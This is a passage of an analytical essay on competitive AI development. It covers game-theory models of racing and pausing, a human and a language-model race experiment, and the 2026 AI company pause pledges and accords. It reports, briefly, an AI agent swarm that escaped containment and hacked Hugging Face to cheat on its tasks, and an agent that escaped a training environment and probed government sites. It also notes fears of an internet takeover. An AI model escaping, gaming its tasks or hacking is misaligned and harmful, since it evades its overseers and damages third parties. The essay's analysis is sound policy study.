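The cut-offs come from the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down. Dropping from full speed to the pace of safety costs it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 a year. If its rival slows down too, the firm gets back 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, because the rival takes less of its business. Slowing down together therefore costs each firm only 0.1, and is worthwhile when the hazard is above 0.1. A leader that slows down alone loses the full 0.25, and the danger returns when its rival catches up and passes the safety level, so it will slow down alone only if the hazard is above 0.25.

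Between the cut-offs, the firms are in something like an assurance game, where whether it is wise to slow down depends on what the rival does. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different figures, in which a firm with a small lead slows down. If its rival catches up and then matches its pace, both are safe for good. If the rival keeps racing, the firm has traded its lead for a short period of safety and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

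Below the lower cut-off, both firms prefer the race, as players in a deadlock do. When the hazard is 0.08, racing is worth 5.6 to each firm and pacing is worth 5, even though a race has a 55% chance of ending in disaster within ten years. The firms accept this risk because they would lose only their future profits in a disaster. Everyone else might lose a great deal, but they have no say in how fast the firms go.

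### Patience and concern for others

When the hazard is constant, more patience would not make these firms slow down, because the discount rate *r* cancels out of the comparison between racing and pacing and so affects neither cut-off. Patience helps only if the danger grows as capability gets further ahead of safety, since patient firms care more about the worse risks later in the race. So more foresight might do little to slow an AI race if most of the risk comes as soon as the firms pass the safety level.

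Concern for others has a more reliable effect. Fudenberg and Koh remark that firms could sustain pacing more easily if they counted any of the losses to society from a disaster. A little concern might be enough. With the hazard at 0.08, a firm would prefer joint pacing if it minded the harm to everyone else as much as losing about another fifteen months of profit.

This need not conflict with the careful lab's argument, in which an altruist has a reason to race. That argument requires a real difference in how carefully the competitors would behave. Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that the two firms are equally careful and that the danger depends only on how far the leading firm is above the safety level, so neither firm can make the world safer by getting there first.

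### Secret progress and late pauses

Pacing can be harder if firms can hide what they are building. In another version of the model, a firm sees its rival's new AI system only after a delay. The rival can secretly speed up during the delay and build a lead. The other firm races once it finds out, but it can't close the gap. Using the same figures as before, the table shows how long the delay can be before cheating becomes worthwhile.

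| Yearly hazard | Chance of disaster in the first year of a race | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 6.7 | 5 | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 0.12 | 11% | 4.5 | 5 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 14% | 4.0 | 5 | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 18% | 3.3 | 5 | 4.6 years |
| 0.30 | 26% | 2.5 | 5 | No limit |

Secrecy is most harmful when the hazard is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator.

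*Racing to the Precipice* found the opposite, that knowing more about rivals made things worse. The results differ because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they see. AI companies release new systems several times a year, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably more realistic for most of the race. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* may fit better near the end, if a single last step decides who wins and leaves no time to respond.

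Their treatment of secrecy is too optimistic in assuming that a hidden system earns no money and poses no danger until its release. These assumptions would fail if the system helped a company with its own research or escaped during testing.

A pause also becomes less attractive the longer the firms have been racing. Systems that are already above the safety level stay dangerous during a pause, and profits stop growing until safety catches up. With a hazard of 0.2, two evenly matched firms will pause for up to about 19 months to let safety catch up. If catching up would take longer, they prefer to keep racing. Safety advances at half the firms' top speed in this example, so they reach that point after about 19 months of racing. Firms that intend to slow down once the danger is obvious may therefore no longer want to by then.

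### How much of the speed comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster labs develop AI when they compete than they would under a common rule. In Gan's model, three labs progress from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Under a rule that set the same research effort for every lab, chosen to serve their joint interests, it would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The estimates for the common rule are only as reliable as these assumptions and others about how safety research works.

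The labs go faster than the rule would have them go, for two reasons. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, much as each of the ten herders bears only a tenth of the damage to the pasture. Each also wants to arrive first to improve its odds of winning a commercial prize, although no lab's odds improve if all three speed up together.

Gan finds that the contest for the prize matters more in his main case than labs' disregard for part of the danger. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. Removing it after the disregard closes less of the gap, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives every reason for speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger. On average over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If Gan assumes a 25% risk at full speed instead of 75%,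 it accounts for 44%.

Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then calculated how strong the contest would have to be to make them do so. At that speed, finishing a month earlier adds 8.3 percentage points to the cumulative hazard. Impatience and the shared danger together would justify only 0.75 percentage points. Gan attributes the rest to the prize, but he did not measure how much real labs care about it, and in those labs the rest might also come from overconfidence or from leaders who don't believe in the danger.

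The importance of the prize gives the ambition diagnosis some support, since labs that didn't want to be first would go much more slowly. But Gan's labs would all do better under the common rule, so they are not in a deadlock. Similarly, hockey players who badly wanted to win still voted for helmets.

His results give less support to the idea that one careful lab can make the race safe. If a single lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than if all three followed the rule. More safety research also has limited value if the labs don't slow down. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%.

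Complete openness would work better in the model. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan adds that real labs publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### When would a country hold back?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* applies similar reasoning to two states competing to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. It argues that self-interest alone could lead them to a moratorium. Each state either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both states. A state that pauses avoids this risk but is less likely to win. The important number is *C*, the harm from losing control, measured as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

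Take two evenly matched states in a contest where the loser gets nothing, with fairly little uncertainty about who would win. The formulas in the appendix then give these results:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. This is an assurance game.
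- If *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

The same two countries could therefore be in any of these situations, depending on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. If they disagree, they may be playing different games.

Suppose one state has a clear lead and would win 88% of the time if both behaved alike, and *C* is 2. The leader does best to pause whatever its rival does, since it would still have a 62% chance of winning if the rival raced. The weaker state does best to race whatever the leader does, because pausing would leave it with only a 12% chance. The leader therefore needs no persuading to pause, but an agreement would have to offer the weaker state something in return for pausing.

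The "moratorium" in this model is closer to careful development than to a ban, because when both states pause, one of them still wins the contest and gets superintelligence safely. The states also choose only once, so neither can respond if the other cheats. *C* is also hard to observe. As evidence that governments see a growing danger, the paper cites open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024, but none of these required governments to give up much. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

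*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, the players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be, although many people expect a big enough danger to make competitors stop. A shared danger affects a player's decision only if that decision changes how likely the danger is. If a rival will build the technology anyway, and would be just as likely to cause a disaster, the player faces the same expected loss whether it races or holds back. The size of that loss therefore doesn't affect the choice, which depends only on the prize.

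The severity of a catastrophe therefore matters less than how much one competitor's restraint would reduce its likelihood. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state that pauses may still win, in which case nobody loses control, so a high enough *C* can make pausing its better choice. The careful lab likewise had to compare a 25% chance of catastrophe with a 20% chance, and the 20% chance would still have been lower if the catastrophe were ten times worse.

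*Against racing to AGI* illustrates the same point with simpler numbers. It represents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both restrain, 2 if both race and 0 for restraining alone. It first lowers the payoff for a joint race from 2 to 1, because advocates of racing underestimate the risks. This makes a joint race a worse outcome but doesn't prevent it, since a state still gets 4 instead of 3 by racing when its rival restrains. The game changes only when the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because a lead in AI may not bring lasting dominance over other countries, which could steal the technology or sabotage it. A state then gains nothing by racing if its rival restrains.

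If this is right, people who want to stop the race might achieve more by casting doubt on the prize than by describing the danger. But the payoffs are illustrations, and many officials in Washington and Beijing may believe the prize is enormous. According to the paper, expecting a race can also create one, because a country that treats its rival's participation as certain gives the rival a reason to take part.

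### People in a laboratory race

Models assume that players weigh the risks and act accordingly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, tests how people actually behave in a game adapted from *To regulate or not* (2019). In that earlier model, unsafe developers advance faster and avoid the cost of safety precautions, but they may suffer a setback.

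The researchers recruited people online, paired them up and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Each player earned 1 point in a round if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

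A winner who had played Unsafe might then lose everything in a setback. The chance of this was proportional to how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, from half the prize plus nine rounds at 1 point. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 68 points each, multiplied by their chance of escaping the setback.

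| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | How often players chose Unsafe after the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

Mutual safety becomes the better outcome only when the maximum risk is above about 13%, so the 10% version is not a dilemma, and players who raced in it were not failing to cooperate. In the other two versions, both players lost a great deal by racing.

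Even in the 90% version, though, a player could exploit a rival who always chose Safe. In a nine-round race, choosing Unsafe once would be enough to win by half a step, with a 10% chance of a setback, and would raise the player's expected score from about 59 points to 99. A little cheating might also bring a large gain in a real race where being slightly ahead brings most of the reward.

The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The results for the 338 people in the main analysis supported neither prediction.

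The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high after the rival had just done so. This looks like conditional cooperation. But players who chose Unsafe in the first round, before their rival had done anything, also tended to choose it more often later, so they seem to have brought some of their behaviour into the game.

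These findings need confirmation, because the researchers had not predicted them. In the type of analysis they had registered in advance, the link with the rival's last move was weaker and not quite statistically significant. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often in some circumstances, but the result was significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the main analysis. Comparing the three risk levels is also problematic, because the researchers tested them at different times and with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the players at the 10% risk level and 23% at the 60% level.

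The experiment gives some support to the coordination diagnosis, since a taste for gambling did not explain who raced. But it did not measure patience or concern for others, so those traits may still matter. One result suggests a lack of foresight. Players chose Unsafe just as readily in the 90% version as in the 60% version, although for someone who chose it at the average rate, the chance of losing everything after winning was about 50% rather than 34%. They did so even though they had passed a test of the rules and could see their own risk on the screen in every round.

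The largest difference from the AI race is that each player's risk was private. Players who raced endangered only their own earnings, and a player who came second was safe from any setback. In the 90% version, a calculating player could do well by staying half a step behind. Staying behind would not protect anyone from an AI catastrophe. A shared danger might make people more careful, because racing would endanger others, or less careful, because their own restraint would protect them only if their rival also held back. The experiment can't show which. It also can't test the careful lab's argument, since no player could protect anyone by winning.

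### Language models as players

The following month, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Among seven models, the share ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Individual people covered almost the whole range, while most models played in a narrow style.

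The researchers also changed a model's character by telling it that its company's executive was more cautious or more willing to take risks. In the seven models they tried this on, going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The incentives stayed the same, so this resembles the experiment that critics of the coordination diagnosis would like to run on people.

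The models may not have understood the race well. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is small and was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 37% of those that required working out the current state of the race. A model that knows the rules but loses track of the race may just be doing what the description of its executive suggests, without weighing the risks.

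## What AI companies did in 2026 after calling for a slower pace

In 2026 the heads of the four biggest American AI companies publicly agreed that AI was advancing too fast, and two of the companies delayed work on their own models. The stakes were higher than in any laboratory game, but this was not a controlled experiment, because the technology, the public mood and the politics all changed while the same people stayed in charge.

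A call for restraint proves little by itself, so it is more useful to look at what the companies gave up and which rules they would accept.

| Diagnosis | What leaders who call for a slowdown do alone | How they respond to a rule that binds everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Little, because a rival would take the lead | They want it, and accept inspection and penalties |
| Immaturity | They slow down after an accident and speed up when the fear fades | They may sign it, but too late or without thinking it through |
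| Ambition | Only what costs them little | They resist it, or want terms that keep them ahead |

The coordination and ambition diagnoses both predict that companies will do little alone, so how companies respond to a binding rule is a better way to tell the two apart.

### A promise withdrawn in February

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development unilaterally if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

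Anthropic gave its competitors as one reason for dropping its pause commitment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's warning that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy added that more careful companies could then no longer study how to make AI safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic was partly attributing its own decision to a coordination failure.

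An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, told critics that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. If so, Anthropic never made the firm promise many people thought it had.

In 2025, OpenAI had added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. If another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment, and its safeguards would have to remain more protective than the industry's. The exception is not evidence that OpenAI loosened its standards.

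Such conditions are reasonable in an assurance game, but each company judges for itself whether its rivals have released it from its promise. Suppose three careful companies each have a 20% chance, independently, of wrongly concluding that a rival has cut corners. The chance that at least one of them will loosen its standards by mistake is then 49%, and once one does, the other two have a real reason to follow.

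### What the employees asked for

In July, employees of the competing companies jointly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, which they believed the world did not have. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" down.

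The signatories included senior leaders at AI companies, among them Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Such knowledge could end the race if it is an assurance game, but not if it is a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios described it. Leo Gao of OpenAI was more pessimistic, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". But within weeks, OpenAI briefly stopped part of its training.

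### OpenAI pauses first

That summer, OpenAI lost control of a swarm of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. OpenAI then found it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra. It slowed Astra's development, as its own framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

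On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI used the pause to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, and kept its largest planned training run on hold afterwards.

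Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip". OpenAI's circumstances explain the difference better than the character of each company's leaders does. OpenAI's agents had escaped, and its policy called for slowing down. Judging by the leaders' character, one would probably have expected Anthropic, which had built its reputation on caution, to pause first.

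The pause also gives the immaturity diagnosis some support, because OpenAI improved its monitoring only after the accident, when it could have done so before. But although OpenAI had reserved the right to loosen its standards if its rivals were careless, it tightened them without waiting to see what its rivals did.

### Nine hours in September

In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called substantially slowing AI untenable. On 12 September he argued for doing so in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the swarm that attacked Hugging Face, which alarmed him because he thought a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

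He also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive or attack anyone, so researchers could have learned little from them about how to prevent it, and nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. He believed that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps:

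1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. Democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

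The first step makes a slowdown easier to check but does not slow anyone down. So in September, Anthropic was promising to act alone on openness but not to slow down alone.

The leaders of Anthropic's three main rivals endorsed Dario Amodei's essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but he wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

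The details mattered a lot because the four men had not agreed on what "slow" meant. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin wrote that the companies seemed to see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would slow down without some assurance that the other wouldn't take advantage. His description is closer to an assurance game. If he is right about their attitude, inspections might be enough to stop the race without heavy penalties.

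### Sacks's dare

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that their call for a slower pace was either an election-season trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

In Sacks's test, slowing down alone would be good evidence that a company is sincere, but carrying on would be only weak evidence that it isn't, because a sincere company might carry on for fear of its rivals. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company is sincere, and that a sincere company would slow down alone 30% of the time and an insincere one 5% of the time. If the company slows down alone, the chance that it is sincere rises to 86%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 42%.

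Sacks and other critics also argued that American restraint would let adversaries catch up. Berkowitz found no similar change of position in China, where state media called the American plan a bid for dominance. Their suspicion had some basis, since Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described his third step as cooperating with China on safety while keeping export controls. Like Churchill's naval holiday, a slowdown that preserved the leader's advantage could be unattractive even to a rival that only wanted security.

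Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed down by more than their companies' lead, and that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. Even if those companies all slowed down together and used up the whole lead, they would gain at most about a year, the low end of the year or two he hoped for. Any more time would have to come from an agreement with China or from export controls that made the lead longer.

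### The White House accord

On 29 September, AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence." According to Amodei, the accord recommended that the whole industry adopt measures similar to his embedded evaluators.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. As of early December, the first deadlines had not yet passed.

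These six include all four companies whose leaders had endorsed pacing in September. The coordination diagnosis predicts that they would agree to outside checks, but an ambitious company could also agree to them, because none of these deadlines limits how fast a company can go. The commitments are also voluntary. A company that ignored them would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but a rival deciding whether to slow down could not count on either.

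### Six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first major stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text and other data. He wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model.

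*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company would also try waiting 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to alignment and other safety projects.

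Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment.

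That pause was already public. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* had called it the second in three months. Like the August pause, it followed trouble with OpenAI's own agents. By Amodei's account, Anthropic acted before anything had gone wrong with the new model. If his account is accurate, Anthropic's decision is the best example of foresight in the episode.

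OpenAI's proposal leaves out most of what would make it binding. Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies stayed within it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They want to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity limit might miss abilities that a model later gains through reinforcement learning, the type of training that OpenAI had paused in August.

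Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up almost half of a three-month lead over OpenAI, but only about 12 to 23 percent of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. Gaining even one of the extra years he had hoped for in September would take almost nine such delays.

A single delay also doesn't change how fast AI improves afterwards. METR, an evaluation organisation, measures AI models by the length of task they can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported on 20 November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. If every developer had lost six weeks, the figure on that day would have been about 21 hours,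 and would then have kept doubling at the same rate. Anthropic's 14-day wait is more like pacing than its other measures, because it recurs with every new model.

METR's finding does not show that the companies' efforts failed, because the effects of a delay that began in November will not appear until later models come out. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 that month, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. These releases did not break the companies' word, since Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting progress. But by early December there was no sign of the noticeable slowdown that readers of September's headlines might have expected.

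Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a delay is real. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if such a public statement were false. A normal gap between training runs could explain the dates, but is less likely to explain why Anthropic moved 100 people to other work.

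### How tight is the trap?

One reading of 2026 is that the leaders are trapped and were asking for a rule that would let them slow down. The July statement, the short delays and the companies' repeated requests for shared standards all fit this reading well. Market pressure is part of the trap. AI stocks fell after the September announcements, and Martin notes that investors give companies a strong incentive not to slow down, even if their leaders sincerely believe they should.

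But the companies had more freedom to pause than Anthropic's February policy implied. OpenAI paused twice and was still releasing leading models in November. Pausing alone puts a company at a disadvantage that grows with the length of the pause, but a company can withstand a few weeks. The February argument is much more convincing for a year-long pause than for a two-week one.

Leaders can also reduce the pressure on their own companies. In September Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Staying private spared OpenAI some of the pressure Martin describes. Anthropic listed its shares in November and announced its delay less than two weeks later, so being publicly traded evidently doesn't rule out a short delay.

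### Character within a margin

If companies can tolerate short delays, it matters who runs them. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, put numbers on the careful lab's argument. He supposed that advanced AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first and a 60% chance if someone else does. On those figures, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

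A short delay can still be worthwhile. Suppose Anthropic has a 50% chance of being first, and the chance of a good outcome is 80% if it is first and 60% if a rival is, or 70% overall. If a delay would raise the 80% to 82%, it is worthwhile as long as it lowers Anthropic's chance of being first by less than about 4.5 percentage points. A six-week delay might meet that condition if Anthropic had a comfortable lead, but probably wouldn't if a rival were only days behind. So on these assumptions, even a leader who cares only about safety should slow down by an amount that depends on the lead.

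These are one reader's guesses, and they assume that Anthropic is more careful. A second reader guessed that Amodei would put the risk below 1% if his company reached superintelligence first. Someone that confident would see little reason to delay and a very strong reason to get there first.

RogerDearnaley pointed out that when Anthropic delayed, safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn, and he thought Chinese companies were falling behind. If he is right, Anthropic lost less ground to its competitors than the six weeks suggest. Anthropic probably would not have delayed at all without some concern for safety, but it might not have dared to if OpenAI had been moving at full speed.

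Amodei believes character can do more than this, because one company's good practices can give others more reason to copy them. He calls this a "race to the top". When recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why, and he says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice.

According to GovAI's analysis, company frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because its competitors hadn't made the same commitment. This history suggests that competition can spread practices that attract staff or reassure customers, but a long pause does neither and puts revenue at risk.

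### What the companies stood to gain

The companies also had selfish reasons to call for restraint. The midterm elections were 51 days away when the four leaders spoke, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. Altman said the shift would have a downside but would help maintain confidence in American companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

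A company that loses control of its own agents also has commercial reasons to stop and fix them. The news site Semafor commented on OpenAI's slowdown that "Safety is the product", since few customers will keep buying something unreliable. OpenAI was short of computing power too. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan so that it could keep serving existing ones. Pausing some training could free up computers for customers, though nobody has shown that this was a motive.

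Selfish motives alone don't prove the ambition diagnosis. Kant's devils also wanted laws for selfish reasons, and the hockey players who voted for helmets were protecting their own heads. A company that expects to profit from a limit on everyone's speed has a reason to support the limit and may keep to it. The charge of regulatory capture is more serious because, if true, the rules would burden smaller competitors while leaving the leaders free to race.

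The companies partly met Sacks's challenge, since both slowed some of their work without waiting for a law. But a delay of a few weeks is a smaller sacrifice than he seems to have had in mind. If 60% of sincere companies and 40% of insincere ones would accept such a short delay, a company's accepting it raises the chance that the company is sincere only from 50% to 60%.

The rules they ask for are better evidence. Amodei's proposed legislation includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and he wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. A company seeking regulatory capture would be more likely to want a single weak national law that overrode state laws. Still, large companies can afford auditors and evaluators more easily than small ones, so the proposals could help Anthropic even if it is sincere. OpenAI's plan is harder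 to judge because its proposed limit has no number, inspector or penalty, so any company could easily support it.

Amodei also rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether as "infeasible and undesirable". He may prefer the race to shared restraint, as a player in a deadlock would. But one of his reasons is the danger of letting authoritarian states build AI first, and an American ban would not bind them. We could find out which he prefers only if someone offered him an enforceable agreement that included China, and no one has.

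If Anthropic's security and alignment still fall short in January, it will have to postpone the training run again or lower its standard. A second delay while its rivals carried on would be much stronger evidence of sincerity than the first, because Anthropic would be giving up more of a lead that Amodei measures in months, this time with public shareholders watching.

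## Which remedies follow from each diagnosis

People who blame immaturity want to improve the competitors or give them time to think. Those who blame the situation want to change what a competitor gains by racing, or what it knows about its rivals. Those who blame ambition want to restrain the competitors whether or not they agree.

### Better people and more time

Moral education and moral enhancement work if they raise people's concern for others above the threshold for cooperation, which is one third in the standard prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary people cause many of the harms Persson and Savulescu describe, so the moral enhancement they propose would need to reach almost everyone.

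Making people kinder can also make them favour their own group. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2011 that oxytocin, a hormone that had seemed to increase trust, had this effect on Dutch men. A drug that did the same to ministers or directors could speed up a race, since loyalty to their own side is one reason they race. Later studies have cast doubt on whether oxytocin nasal spray changes behaviour much.

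Choosing leaders of good character is a smaller task, because a handful of people decide how fast the leading companies move, but someone must have the power to choose them. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which answered to a charitable mission and not to investors, dismissed Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to take him back. Whoever was right about Altman, a board can't select leaders for character if staff and investors can overrule it.

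Time for reflection could help people who have good values but haven't thought things through. Ord hopes that humanity, once it is safe from extinction, will spend a long period deciding what future it wants. Amodei proposes a much shorter legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months if it applied to every improvement from January 2027. He also estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, during which its other research continued, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

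### A promise that binds only if the rival joins

A promise to hold back is dangerous in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who keeps it gets 0 if the rival races. A safer promise takes effect only if the rival makes it too.

Suppose two AI companies can each sign a pledge to hold back. Once both have signed, an outside body punishes either company if it races. Until then, both are free to race. As before, each company gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. The table shows one company's payoffs.

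| | The rival signs | The rival doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| **The company signs** | 3 | 1 |
| **The company doesn't sign** | 1 | 1 |

Signing can't leave the company worse off, because one signature binds nobody, and it leaves the company 2 better off if the rival signs too. The company should therefore sign even if it thinks there is only a 1% chance that the rival will. In the assurance game, a player needed to be more than 50% confident that the other would show restraint before doing the same. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome the prisoner's dilemma, but an unconditional one is not.

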